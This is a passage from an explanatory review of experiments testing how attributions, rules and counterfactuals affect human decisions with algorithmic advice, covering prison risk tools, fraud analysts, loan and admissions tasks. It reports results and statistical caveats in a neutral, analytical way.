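| Group | Probability, before | Probability, after | 0–10 score, before | 0–10 score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay participants, round 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Lay participants, round 3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
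| Professionals, first group (25) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Professionals, second group (14) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Professionals improved more than lay participants when they saw probabilities, but the improvement may overstate how much the algorithm helped. In rounds 2 and 3, lay participants who never saw the algorithm had an AUC of 0.65, almost as high as the AUC of those who revised their answers after seeing it. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expected help may have put less effort into their first answers. The professionals had no control group, so nobody knows how well they would have done without the algorithm. The figures are also imprecise because only 3 of the 11 prisoners had reoffended, which leaves 24 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender to compare.

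People with a background in criminology or prison work revised 37% of their estimates, compared with 26% for lay participants and 13% for data scientists. This suggests that professionals do not always resist advice. But some of these professionals thought they were using the RisCanvi algorithm they already knew, despite being told otherwise, and none were accountable for their predictions.

The experiment did not vary explanations for professionals. According to an appendix, one lay group in the first round also saw the features that mattered most to the algorithm. But that group saw numerical risks, while the comparison group saw only categories such as "high", so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the features. There is no sign that the features helped, since the two groups had final AUCs of 0.61 and 0.62.

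### What the professionals wanted

Most prison professionals wanted the expert to make the final decision. Among the participants with a background in criminology or prison work, 48% preferred a system that suggests one answer and lets the expert give another, and 38% preferred one that offers several options and leaves the risk level to the expert. In focus groups, staff said that an algorithm could help them train new colleagues, make assessments more consistent and check difficult cases. They also wanted colleagues to review each other's assessments and developers to update the algorithm often.

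Prison staff were less interested in reasons for the score than in the items that went into it. Most items allow only "yes", "maybe" or "no", which staff considered too crude to describe a prisoner. Some admitted offsetting a high value on one item with a lower value on another so that the final score matched their own view. Counterfactuals could make this easier by showing staff which answer to change.

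Counterfactuals might still suit prison staff better than judges. Professionals in the experiment gave factors that can change, such as a poor response to psychological treatment, more weight than other participants did, and they thought of risk as something to reduce. A counterfactual about treatment could suggest what to work on before release, whereas the PSA's counterfactuals concerned only age and criminal history. Staff would have to remember that changing a factor may lower the score without making the person less dangerous.

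Attributions could have revealed that a drinking problem lowered a prisoner's predicted risk in the experiment's model. The model's regression gave alcohol abuse a weight of −0.89, while the experts who developed the original RisCanvi had given it +3. A negative weight can arise when several factors overlap, and it need not make the model less accurate, but a psychologist who saw it on a chart would have had good reason to question it.

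### Answering for a score that nobody can check

Accountability gives professionals a reason to discount an explanation. A judge can defend a decision by citing a defendant's missed court dates, but "the tool would have recommended less supervision for a different record" does not justify it by itself. One focus group participant in the RisCanvi study said, "The decision you make is yours." But neither study varied accountability, so neither can separate its effect from those of training, experience and familiarity with the tool.

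People who must answer for a decision may also want an explanation because they need to know when the advice is wrong. The Dutch probation service, Reclassering Nederland, says the decision always rests with the professional. Its staff used a risk tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year, according to Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*. The Dutch justice inspectorate found that the software had been swapping the formulas for prisoners and suspects since 2018. In most cases this made the risk look too low, particularly for drug users and people with severe mental illness.

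A Dutch minister told parliament, in an answer reproduced on berthub.eu, that implementation errors had put about 21% of cases in the wrong category for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the official text from Officiële Bekendmakingen. One of OxRec's developers told NL Times that the errors came from the local software, in which the original developers had not been involved.

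Public accounts do not make clear whether probation staff saw any explanation of the scores. An attribution chart might have alerted them if it showed that a serious drug problem added almost nothing to someone's risk. A counterfactual would have helped only if it involved the affected factor. A rule could have described the faulty formula's behaviour accurately and still given staff no reason to suspect the formula was wrong.

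## Fraud analysts reviewing transactions

Fraud analysts are professionals, like judges and prison staff, but they spend only about a minute on each decision, and payment records later show which transactions were fraudulent. Researchers can therefore test explanations on analysts doing their usual job with a familiar tool. Two experiments did this with the same three analysts, using transactions from one online retailer.

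### The review queue

The retailer used a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to give every transaction a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system automatically approved most transactions that scored below 500 and declined most that scored above 617. Analysts reviewed those in between, along with a few others that the retailer's own rules flagged.

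For each transaction, an analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. The analyst then approves the order, declines it or escalates it to a senior colleague, who may do more research or contact the customer. Escalation is much more likely to produce the right answer, but it takes far longer, and the retailer judges analysts on speed as well as correctness.

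Because the system has already handled the clearest cases, analysts mostly see those the model cannot classify with confidence. About 15% of these are fraudulent. Fraud is rarer in data without this filtering. It makes up 3.49% of transactions in the public card dataset that *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) uses. Even in the review queue, an analyst who approved every transaction would be right about 85% of the time while stopping no fraud.

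### What each mistake costs

Accuracy also treats all errors alike, although approving a fraud usually costs the retailer more than turning away a genuine customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured performance with percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

PDR = [ Σ (β + δλ)vᵢ over declined legitimate orders + Σ αvᵢ over approved frauds ] / Σ (1 + λ)vᵢ over all legitimate orders

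Here vᵢ is the value of order i in dollars. The other symbols stand for estimates that the researchers based on data and on conversations with the analysts:

- λ = 3 is the value of a customer's future purchases, as a multiple of the current order.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a wrongly declined customer does not complete the purchase another way.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that this customer never comes back.
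- α = 3 is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the order. It covers the refund, the lost goods and card processing fees, as well as the risk of penalties and further fraud.

With these values, a legitimate $100 order is worth $400 to the retailer, including future purchases. Wrongly declining it costs $80 on average, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of losing $300. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300.

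Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The table compares approving everything with declining the 25 most suspicious orders, 10 of which are fraudulent.

| | Approve everything | Decline 25 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Legitimate orders declined | 0 of 85 | 15 of 85 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Loss | $4,500 | $2,700 |
| PDR | 13.2% | 7.9% |

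The more selective analyst makes more mistakes but loses much less money. If escalation is not an option, these costs make it worth declining any order with more than about a 21% chance of fraud. An analyst who only wanted to be right as often as possible would approve orders until the chance reached 50%. Order values matter too, because missing one $1,000 fraud costs as much as wrongly declining about 38 legitimate $100 orders.

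PDR counts only the retailer's losses. If the system blocks someone from buying a winter coat or a child's medicine, PDR records a lost sale and perhaps a lost customer. It is a good measure of what the business wants from its analysts, but it leaves out much of the moral harm a wrong decision could do.

### The first experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the three analysts 1,300 past transactions from the review queue. Half were fraudulent, because the researchers had deliberately included more fraud than analysts normally see. The analysts could approve or decline each transaction but not escalate it.

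The analysts first reviewed 200 transactions with no help from the model, then 200 with its score, and finally 900 with the score and an explanation. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter each explained 300 of the 900. All three methods produce attributions, and the screen displayed them in the same way. It listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the fraud score and green if they lowered it.

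TreeInterpreter works only with models made of decision trees. It follows a transaction down each tree and records how the predicted risk changes at every split. If the fraud rate is 10% among transactions reaching a split on the shipping address and 25% on the branch this transaction takes, the address gets a contribution of +15 percentage points. TreeInterpreter then averages the contributions over all the trees.

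| Shown to analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Time per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

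The analysts were most accurate and slowest when they had only the data. Adding the score saved about 15 seconds per transaction but lowered accuracy to about the level of guessing. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score was a poor guide because all the transactions were close to the model's decision threshold. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of .08, which they counted as significant because they had set their limit at .10 instead of the usual .05.

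Analysts were more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but the differences were not statistically significant. Explanations also did not significantly change decision time. Analysts decided faster with TreeInterpreter than with the other two methods, although Jesus and colleagues warn that distractions or a slow connection can easily distort decision times.

The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, only 23.5% of the features in a LIME explanation also appeared in the TreeInterpreter explanation of the same transaction. The overlap was 41% for LIME and SHAP, and 53% for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. LIME's explanations were also repetitive, using only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of them. This may be why the analysts were less likely to say that LIME helped them decide faster, since reasons that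 barely change from one order to the next give an analyst little help in telling the orders apart.

The choice of baseline can also change a SHAP attribution, and fraud detection has no obvious "average transaction" to use as one. Psychoula and colleagues explained the same transaction once with only legitimate transactions as the reference data and once with only fraudulent ones. For random forests, the two explanations differed noticeably. An analyst who sees only the six bars cannot know which reference data was used.

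### A second experiment with the usual fraud rate

In a follow-up first released in 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues had the same three analysts review transactions they had not seen before. The study used more transactions than the original, 500 for each type of information shown. This time about 15% were fraudulent, as in the real queue, and analysts could escalate a transaction.

The study included two kinds of fake explanation as controls, similar to the placebo heatmap in the photograph experiment. Random explanations listed features picked by chance. Irrelevant explanations listed details that have nothing to do with fraud, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address. If the fake explanations had worked as well as the real ones, any benefit could have come from seeing an explanation at all rather than from its content.

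| Shown to analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Escalated | Time per transaction | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
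| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

Analysts could see the transaction data in every condition. Jesus and colleagues had also used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models.

The score again made analysts faster. It also raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points (p = .03), but PDR hardly changed. Analysts declined fewer legitimate orders but caught about the same share of frauds, and missed frauds are the more expensive mistakes. The mismatch between accuracy and PDR was even clearer with LIME, which had the highest accuracy in the experiment and the worst PDR. None of the conditions reached the 85% accuracy that analysts would have had by approving every order.

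Explanations did not significantly improve PDR, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP (p = .01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = .03). The results were similar after adjusting for transaction value and differences between analysts. For a business that pays analysts to clear a queue, explanations that slow them down without improving their decisions add to labor costs with no offsetting benefit.

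The reported times include a 600-second penalty for each escalated transaction, to represent the senior analyst's work. With the score, escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of transactions, which cut the average penalty by about 22 seconds per transaction (3.7% of 600). The total saving was 28 seconds, so the analysts' own reviews became only about 6 seconds faster. The same calculation suggests that most of the slowdown with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter was extra reviewing time, about 10 seconds in each case.

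The order of the conditions complicates these comparisons. Analysts saw the data first, then the score and then the explanations, so practice may account for some of the speed they gained with the score. Practice cannot account for their later slowdown with explanations, but unfamiliarity might. TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw, and the fake explanations came last, when analysts may already have learned to ignore unhelpful lists.

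The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. With 500 transactions per condition and a 15% fraud rate, each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and between 38% and 41% when they also saw a real explanation. The difference of about seven frauds per condition could matter to a retailer if real, but it could easily be due to chance. The evidence therefore does not rule out a small benefit or a small harm from explanations.

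### More confident but no better

Analysts felt that the real explanations helped. With them, analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone (p < .001). They also tended to rate the information on the screen more highly (p < .06).

The fake explanations did not raise these ratings. Analysts were less confident than with real explanations and about as confident as with the score alone. They rated the quality of the information even lower than when they had only the transaction data, although that data was still on the screen. They evidently noticed that the listed features made little sense. Yet their PDR and accuracy were about the same as with real explanations, and they did not escalate more transactions even though they were less confident.

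These results make it unlikely that the analysts were ignoring the explanations. They could tell sensible reasons from nonsense, but the sensible reasons did not help them find fraud. In the photograph experiment, even a placebo heatmap may have helped by drawing people's attention to the main object. Highlighting may have helped fraud analysts less because they already knew which parts of a transaction to check.

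In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions, so that they could learn when to trust them. They also wanted the explanation to rearrange the screen and bring the important details together, whereas in the experiment it was one more thing to read. The experiment also lacked the regular feedback that analysts get at work, which might have taught them how to use the explanation.

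### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Neither experiment found a reliable improvement in accuracy when analysts who already had the score also saw an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues say their conclusions differ drastically from those of the first experiment, which they describe as finding a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. But the 2021 paper reports that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

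Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the fraud rate. Analysts used to seeing 15% fraud will approve most transactions, and this habit was wrong far more often than usual in the first experiment because half the transactions were fraudulent. If the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of legitimate orders in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and between 78% and 81% with explanations. They would no longer have been most accurate with data alone.

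The ranking would change again if every order in that recalculated sample had the same value. PDR would be about 12% with data only, 14% with the score, and 12% with each of the explanation methods. With data alone, analysts would do about as well as with a score and an explanation added, but they would take longer.

In the first experiment, in 2021, analysts caught fewer frauds and declined more legitimate orders with the score than with data only, so they would have done worse with it at any fraud rate. In the follow-up, they caught slightly more frauds and declined fewer legitimate orders with the score. The fraud rate therefore cannot explain why the score seemed harmful in the first experiment and helpful in the second. The difference may be due to chance, because the first result rests on 200 transactions per condition. The option to escalate may also have changed how analysts handled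 doubtful cases.

Both experiments used just three analysts, who were the only ones available for this task. The results therefore describe that team fairly well, but a less experienced team might rely more on explanations. The transactions were historical, so a wrong answer did not cost the retailer money or block a customer's purchase.

### Replacing the analysts with software

Experiments with professionals are expensive, so researchers would like to know in advance which explanations are worth testing. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained machine-learning models to simulate the analysts in the follow-up. Each simulated analyst was a random forest that received the transaction data, the fraud score and, in most cases, an explanation. It learned from 1,000 transactions with known outcomes and classified another 500. The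 table compares the simulated analysts' PDR with that of the retailer's fraud model and the human analysts (lower is better).

| Information | Fraud model | Simulated analyst | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Each row uses different transactions, so some of the variation between rows is unrelated to explanations. The fraud model's PDR varies from 10.2% to 16.4%, even though the model used no explanations. After accounting for uncertainty, Martin and colleagues found that none of the explanations gave the simulated analyst an advantage over the score alone, which matches the result for the human analysts.

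This agreement is less informative than it may seem. An attribution is calculated from the transaction and the fraud model, so it cannot contain new facts about the buyer. It mainly helps a busy analyst by showing which of 112 features deserve attention, but a simulated analyst doesn't need this help because it reads all 112 every time. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that simulation cannot replace tests with people.

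The simulated analysts also did not imitate individual human decisions well. Their predictions identified the transactions a human would decline about as well as the original fraud score did. But they were often right where they differed from the humans. Across the three explanation conditions, human analysts approved 145 transactions that the simulated analysts labelled as fraud, and 54 of these, or 37%, were fraudulent. That is well above the 21% at which declining an order becomes worthwhile. These 54 were about two-fifths of all the frauds the humans approved in those conditions.

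The transaction data therefore contained enough information to stop more fraud, but the explanations did not help the analysts find it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human analysts, because the simulated ones had learned from 1,000 known outcomes while the humans got no feedback during the experiment. It still suggests that an explanation focused on cases where analysts tend to err might help more than a general list of important features.

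Martin and colleagues also tried giving the simulated analysts only the score and the six-feature explanation. PDR hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%) and rose from 8.1% to 9.7% with TreeSHAP. With LIME it rose from 10.3% to 15.2%, probably because LIME kept listing the same features. A shorter screen could save time, but nobody has tested it on human analysts. In interviews, the analysts said almost any feature can matter when a transaction is legitimate, so they might not feel safe approving a transaction based on only six.

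### Rules and counterfactuals for fraud staff

All of these experiments tested attributions, so they provide no evidence about how fraud analysts would respond to rules or counterfactuals. In the closest study of rules, *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) designed two dashboards for the Dutch insurer Achmea, which had trained a large set of random forests to detect fraud in sick leave insurance. Only 129 of about 40,000 policies in its data had a fraud label, so a model that classified every policy as non-fraudulent would have been more than 99% accurate.

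One dashboard showed how much each feature contributed, and the other showed a few if-then rules with a measure of how faithfully they described the model. To find the rules, the researchers collected the paths that a policy took through the decision trees, tested them on artificial cases similar to that policy, and removed conditions that made little difference. Unlike Anchors, this method does not aim for a fixed level of precision.

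Five fraud experts preferred the rules because they were clear and concise. However, Collaris and colleagues did not measure whether the rules led to better decisions, and they were uneasy about how readily the experts accepted them. The rules, the feature contributions and a third method identified different features as important. The experts trusted the explanations anyway, even when the researchers encouraged them to question them. They also took the explanations as evidence of what causes fraud, although the model had learned only correlations.

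A clear rule can also reflect a fault in the data. Achmea's records sometimes contained a number such as 9999 in place of a missing value, so the model could produce a condition such as "duration of sickness less than 50 years", which in practice only separates policies with a recorded duration from those without one. An expert might notice that this condition is absurd, but could miss the same fault if the number were more plausible.

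Most research on counterfactuals for fraud has not involved analysts. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a study that used DiCE, the program from the reoffending experiment, to investigate which variables cause a model to detect fraud in cash machine transactions. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, by Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), could help someone audit a system, but it does not test whether a counterfactual helps an analyst decide about a customer.

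Newer systems use large language models to write the explanations. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) propose one for money-laundering alerts, which an analyst must dismiss, monitor or escalate. The system must cite evidence for each claim, and a counterfactual check tests whether the explanation matches the recommendation. For example, if the check removes a payment to a high-risk business from the file, the explanation should stop citing that payment, and the recommendation should change if it depended on it. The researchers tested the system on synthetic data and compared it with other software, so its value to human analysts is still unknown.

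Such checks matter because a well-written reason can be persuasive even when the decision behind it is poor. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an AI agent that could depart from a fraud classifier's output and explain why. The agent's coherent explanations inspired more confidence than its judgement deserved. The paper recommends measuring reliance on a system's explanation separately from reliance on its output. There appear to be no published experiments on how fraud analysts use rules, counterfactuals or these written reasons, although banks may have run unpublished tests.

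## Deciding on loan and university applications

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested all three kinds of explanation on the same loan applications, whereas the fraud experiments tested only one. Cau also led the digit study, but participants in this study made decisions about people.

### One loan task, six conditions

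Cau and Spano recruited 288 people through Prolific, most of whom knew little about approving loans. Each person accepted or rejected eight practice applications, learning the right answer after each one, and then eight more without feedback. An application listed eleven facts, such as the applicant's income, credit history and the amount requested. The AI was a random forest that had been right on 83% of test cases. Each of the six groups had about 48 people and saw something different:

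- The first group saw only the application.
- The second also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence score and its 83% test accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this plus an explanation.
- Similar examples were the three closest applications in the training data, with the AI's prediction for each.
- Attributions were a SHAP bar chart, with purple bars for features that favoured rejection and green bars for features that favoured acceptance.
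- Rules came from Anchors and appeared in a small table with their precision and coverage.
- Counterfactuals were three altered copies of the application from DiCE, the program used in the reoffending experiment, with the changed values highlighted.

Answers were scored against the recorded outcome of the request, accepted or rejected, not against whether the borrower repaid. A participant who recognized a reliable applicant whom the lender had rejected would therefore have been marked wrong. The COMPAS data have a similar problem, because their label partly reflects what the police did.

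Cau and Spano call the task high-stakes because participants earned an extra £0.12 for each right answer, up to £0.96. Participants had a small financial stake but no moral or legal stakes, since nobody gained or lost a loan because of their answers.

### More agreement with wrong advice than with right advice

The AI was right on five of the eight applications in the main session. The table combines the published results for individual applications. The percentages fit a total of 240 people, the combined size of the five groups that saw the AI's advice.

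| AI's advice | AI's confidence | Applications | People who followed it | Rated difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 87.9% | 3.2 |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57.2% | 3.8 |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79.2% | 3.4 |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72.1% | 3.5 |

On average, people followed 69.5% of the right advice and 76.8% of the wrong advice. Their answers were right 52.1% of the time, whereas someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 62.5%.

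The confidence score contributed to the problem. High confidence multiplied the odds that people followed the AI by about 3.4, but the researchers had chosen applications on which the score was a poor indicator of whether the AI was right. The AI was right on two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones.

The scores were also hard to interpret. Low scores ranged from 9% to 43%. A score of 9% cannot be the chance that a prediction between two options is right, because the model would then have predicted the other option. Cau and Spano calculated the scores from a measure of the model's uncertainty and acknowledge that the model was uncalibrated. A participant who read 9% as "almost certainly wrong" would have rejected advice that was usually right.

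None of the explanations significantly changed how people responded to the AI's confidence. The reversed effect that heatmaps had in the digit study did not recur, perhaps because participants could now see the confidence score.

### What each explanation changed

People shown counterfactuals had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with people who had no AI (p = .015), and people shown attributions had about 1.4 times the odds (p = .035). Neither result met the .01 threshold that Cau and Spano set to account for testing several hypotheses. Rules and similar examples did not show even this weaker effect, and accuracy did not differ significantly in direct comparisons between the conditions.

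The paper nevertheless concludes that counterfactuals improved accuracy, based on a later analysis that separated right advice from wrong advice. Counterfactuals had a coefficient of 0.87 on the log-odds of a right answer (p = .0015), with a further −0.84 when the advice was right (p = .013). The paper does not state which kind of advice is the model's baseline. If the baseline is wrong advice, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.4 when the advice was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03).

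The results for agreement support this reading. Because there were only two possible answers, participants were right exactly when they followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Counterfactuals should therefore have changed the log-odds of agreement by −0.87 for wrong advice and +0.03 for correct advice, a difference of 0.90. The published difference is 0.98 (p = .005). It seems to come almost entirely from people following wrong advice less often, although Cau and Spano interpret it as a sign that counterfactuals encourage people to follow correct predictions.

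This effect would be useful because catching errors is a large part of a decision-maker's job. Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar in decisions about defendants, where diverse counterfactuals from the same program helped people when the risk score was wrong. The two results make the effect more plausible, but both came from a large number of comparisons. In the loan experiment, each group made only about 144 decisions with wrong advice, spread over three applications. The baseline group had no AI, so the coefficients also do not show that counterfactuals worked better than the prediction alone.

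The screen layout is an unlikely cause. Similar examples appeared in nearly the same format as counterfactuals, with the differing values highlighted, but had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or difficulty.

Cau and Spano measured cognitive load by asking people how difficult each decision was. The effect of counterfactuals on this rating was about half a point lower when the advice was right than when it was wrong (p < .001). Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals made right advice easier to handle. But the counterfactuals may instead have made people think harder when the advice was wrong, which would fit the higher accuracy on those applications.

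Counterfactuals may have helped people most, but people found them harder to understand than attributions (p = .015). The group shown counterfactuals also rated the prediction, confidence score and accuracy figure as harder to understand than the group with AI alone did (p = .039), although both groups saw the same information.

Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, while another twelve complained that the rules were hard to understand and gave no reasons. One participant found it harder to decide because some rules contained more information than others. Anchors rules do contain more information for close calls. Eight people praised the attributions as clear and helpful, but ten wanted to know why a feature had received its weight.

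### People who enjoy effortful thought

An explanation takes effort to read, so its effect may depend on the reader's "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. Cau and Spano measured it with six statements, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and split participants into low and high groups at the median. They expected the high group to learn more from explanations.

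Among people who saw explanations, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .78) or rated difficulty (p = .47). Both groups said the application mattered most to their decision, followed by the explanation and then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Splitting people at the median puts some with almost identical scores into opposite groups, but using the full range of scores did not reveal a difference either.

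A different pattern appeared in Cau and Spano's *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), which combined some of the loan data with data from an experiment on job applications. Participants in the job experiment decided on candidates using ten facts, including age, education and years of programming experience, and saw an explanation only if they requested one. The AI was a gradient-boosted model with about 78.5% accuracy. The reanalysis covered 242 people, reported as 146 in the loan task and 96 in the job task. These two figures may be swapped, because the two loan groups included had only about 96 people in total.

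The reanalysis compared attributions with what the paper calls model-centric explanations, which were Anchors rules for loans and summaries of the model's overall behavior for jobs. These two types have little in common, because an Anchors rule explains one prediction and doesn't cover cases outside its conditions. The combined result is therefore weak evidence about rules.

When the AI was right, people were more accurate with attributions than with rules or summaries (p = .030). The published coefficients imply a rise from about 49% to 59% when the AI's confidence was low, and from about 73% to 81% when it was high. But anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy when it is right. The comparison also left out people who saw no explanation, so it can't show whether attributions raised accuracy or rules and summaries lowered it.

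Need for cognition mattered when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. The table shows how often people copied the wrong advice, as calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Need for cognition | Rule or summary | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 81% | 62% |
| High | 67% | 80% |

Attributions seem to have reduced overreliance among people who dislike effortful thought and increased it among those who enjoy it (p = .041 for the reversal). The paper's text describes the same pattern but with much lower figures. Overreliance fell from 28% to 11% in the first group and rose from 17% to 24% in the second. The higher figures are more consistent with the loan experiment, where 72.1% of people followed the one wrong recommendation that had low confidence.

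Cau and Spano suggest that concrete reasons kept less reflective people from copying the AI blindly, while more reflective people used the bars to convince themselves that its answer was right. Neither experiment tested this. The reversal rests on only 133 decisions, or about 33 for each cell of the table, and only one application of this kind came from the loan task. A bank would need much stronger evidence before using personality tests to choose which explanations its staff see.

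### Understanding an admissions algorithm

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people could learn the behaviour of a university admissions model. The researchers recruited 202 people through Mechanical Turk in August 2018 and analysed answers from the 199 who passed an attention check. They told participants that an algorithm decided admissions for a master's programme. Participants studied the algorithm and answered questions about it but never decided whether to admit anyone, so the experiment measured understanding, not reliance.

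The researchers invented 100 student profiles that matched a public university's published statistics. Two of them sorted the profiles into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept, and they trained a linear model on these labels. They then built four interfaces by combining two choices:

- A white-box interface had a bar chart that showed how the weighted attributes added up to a decision and where the boundaries between decisions lay. A black-box interface showed only the student's attributes and the decision.
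- An interactive interface let people change a student's attributes and watch the decision respond. A static one let them browse a fixed set of profiles.

A control group saw only a list of the attributes that the algorithm considered.

People can correctly guess that a higher grade average improves an applicant's chances without having learned anything about the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three attributes and asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. Three of the twelve test questions were of this kind. Four asked which change would help an applicant most, and the other five asked participants to predict the algorithm's decisions or choose the strongest applicant.

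| Interface | Right answers (out of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Time | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 min | 4.5 |
| Static black-box | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 min | 4.5 |
| Static white-box | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 min | 4.7 |
| Interactive black-box | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 min | 4.7 |
| Interactive white-box | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 min | 4.5 |

Participants answered about two more questions correctly with interactive interfaces than with static ones, and about one more with white-box interfaces than with black-box ones. According to the paper's text, all four interfaces did better than the control, but the regression table does not mark the small gain from the static black-box interface as significant. Even the best group missed more than a third of the questions, although the study used a linear model, which is among the easiest to explain.

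People took nearly five minutes longer with the interactive interface. That would be far too long to add to each application, but someone who uses the same model for months needs to learn it only once. The extra time may also have caused some of the improvement, since people who spend longer with any interface have more opportunity to learn from it.

White-box interfaces improved test scores but didn't make people feel that they understood the algorithm better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart showed people how complicated the model was, or that the effort of reading it made them less confident. Participants with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly, while those with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but didn't score better. Neither education nor technical experience changed which interface worked best.

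The study does not compare rules, counterfactuals and attributions. The white-box chart is an exact attribution because the model is linear. The interactive version lets people find counterfactuals themselves, for example by raising a student's test score until "weak reject" becomes "weak accept", but it does not search for the smallest change. No group received a rule. People who could experiment without seeing the chart scored about one point higher than people who saw the chart but could not experiment. However, the paper does not report a statistical test of that difference, and the first group also took longer.

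Trust did not differ significantly between any of the groups. In their comments, some participants objected to letting a machine make such a decision, even if its workings were clear. Others said that an algorithm would miss exceptional cases, or that they wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person. Explaining how the algorithm weighs test scores does not address the wish to be heard by a person. The unnamed attributes also made some participants suspicious, but every group saw them, so they do not explain why trust was similar across the interfaces.

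### Which explanation applicants prefer

Applicants need different things from an explanation than the person who decides. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between explanations of an automated loan decision. In each choice, one explanation was a counterfactual and the other ranked the features that had influenced the decision, a form of attribution. The two also differed in how many features they mentioned and how specific those features were.

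In the main loan study, 960 people recruited through Mechanical Turk each made six such choices. Ramon and colleagues randomly assigned them to read about either a laptop loan of $900 to $2,500 or a mortgage of $100,000 to $180,000, and about either an approval or a refusal.

After an approval, people clearly preferred rankings of the features for and against the decision. The results imply that a typical respondent would choose a ranking over a counterfactual about 83% of the time for a mortgage and 86% for a laptop loan, if the explanations were otherwise alike. After a refusal, preferences for the formats did not differ significantly for either loan. An earlier study with 216 people, which included only refusals, gave the same result. People therefore did not prefer counterfactuals even after a refusal, although the paper's abstract says that counterfactuals are unpopular "unless they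 follow a negative outcome".

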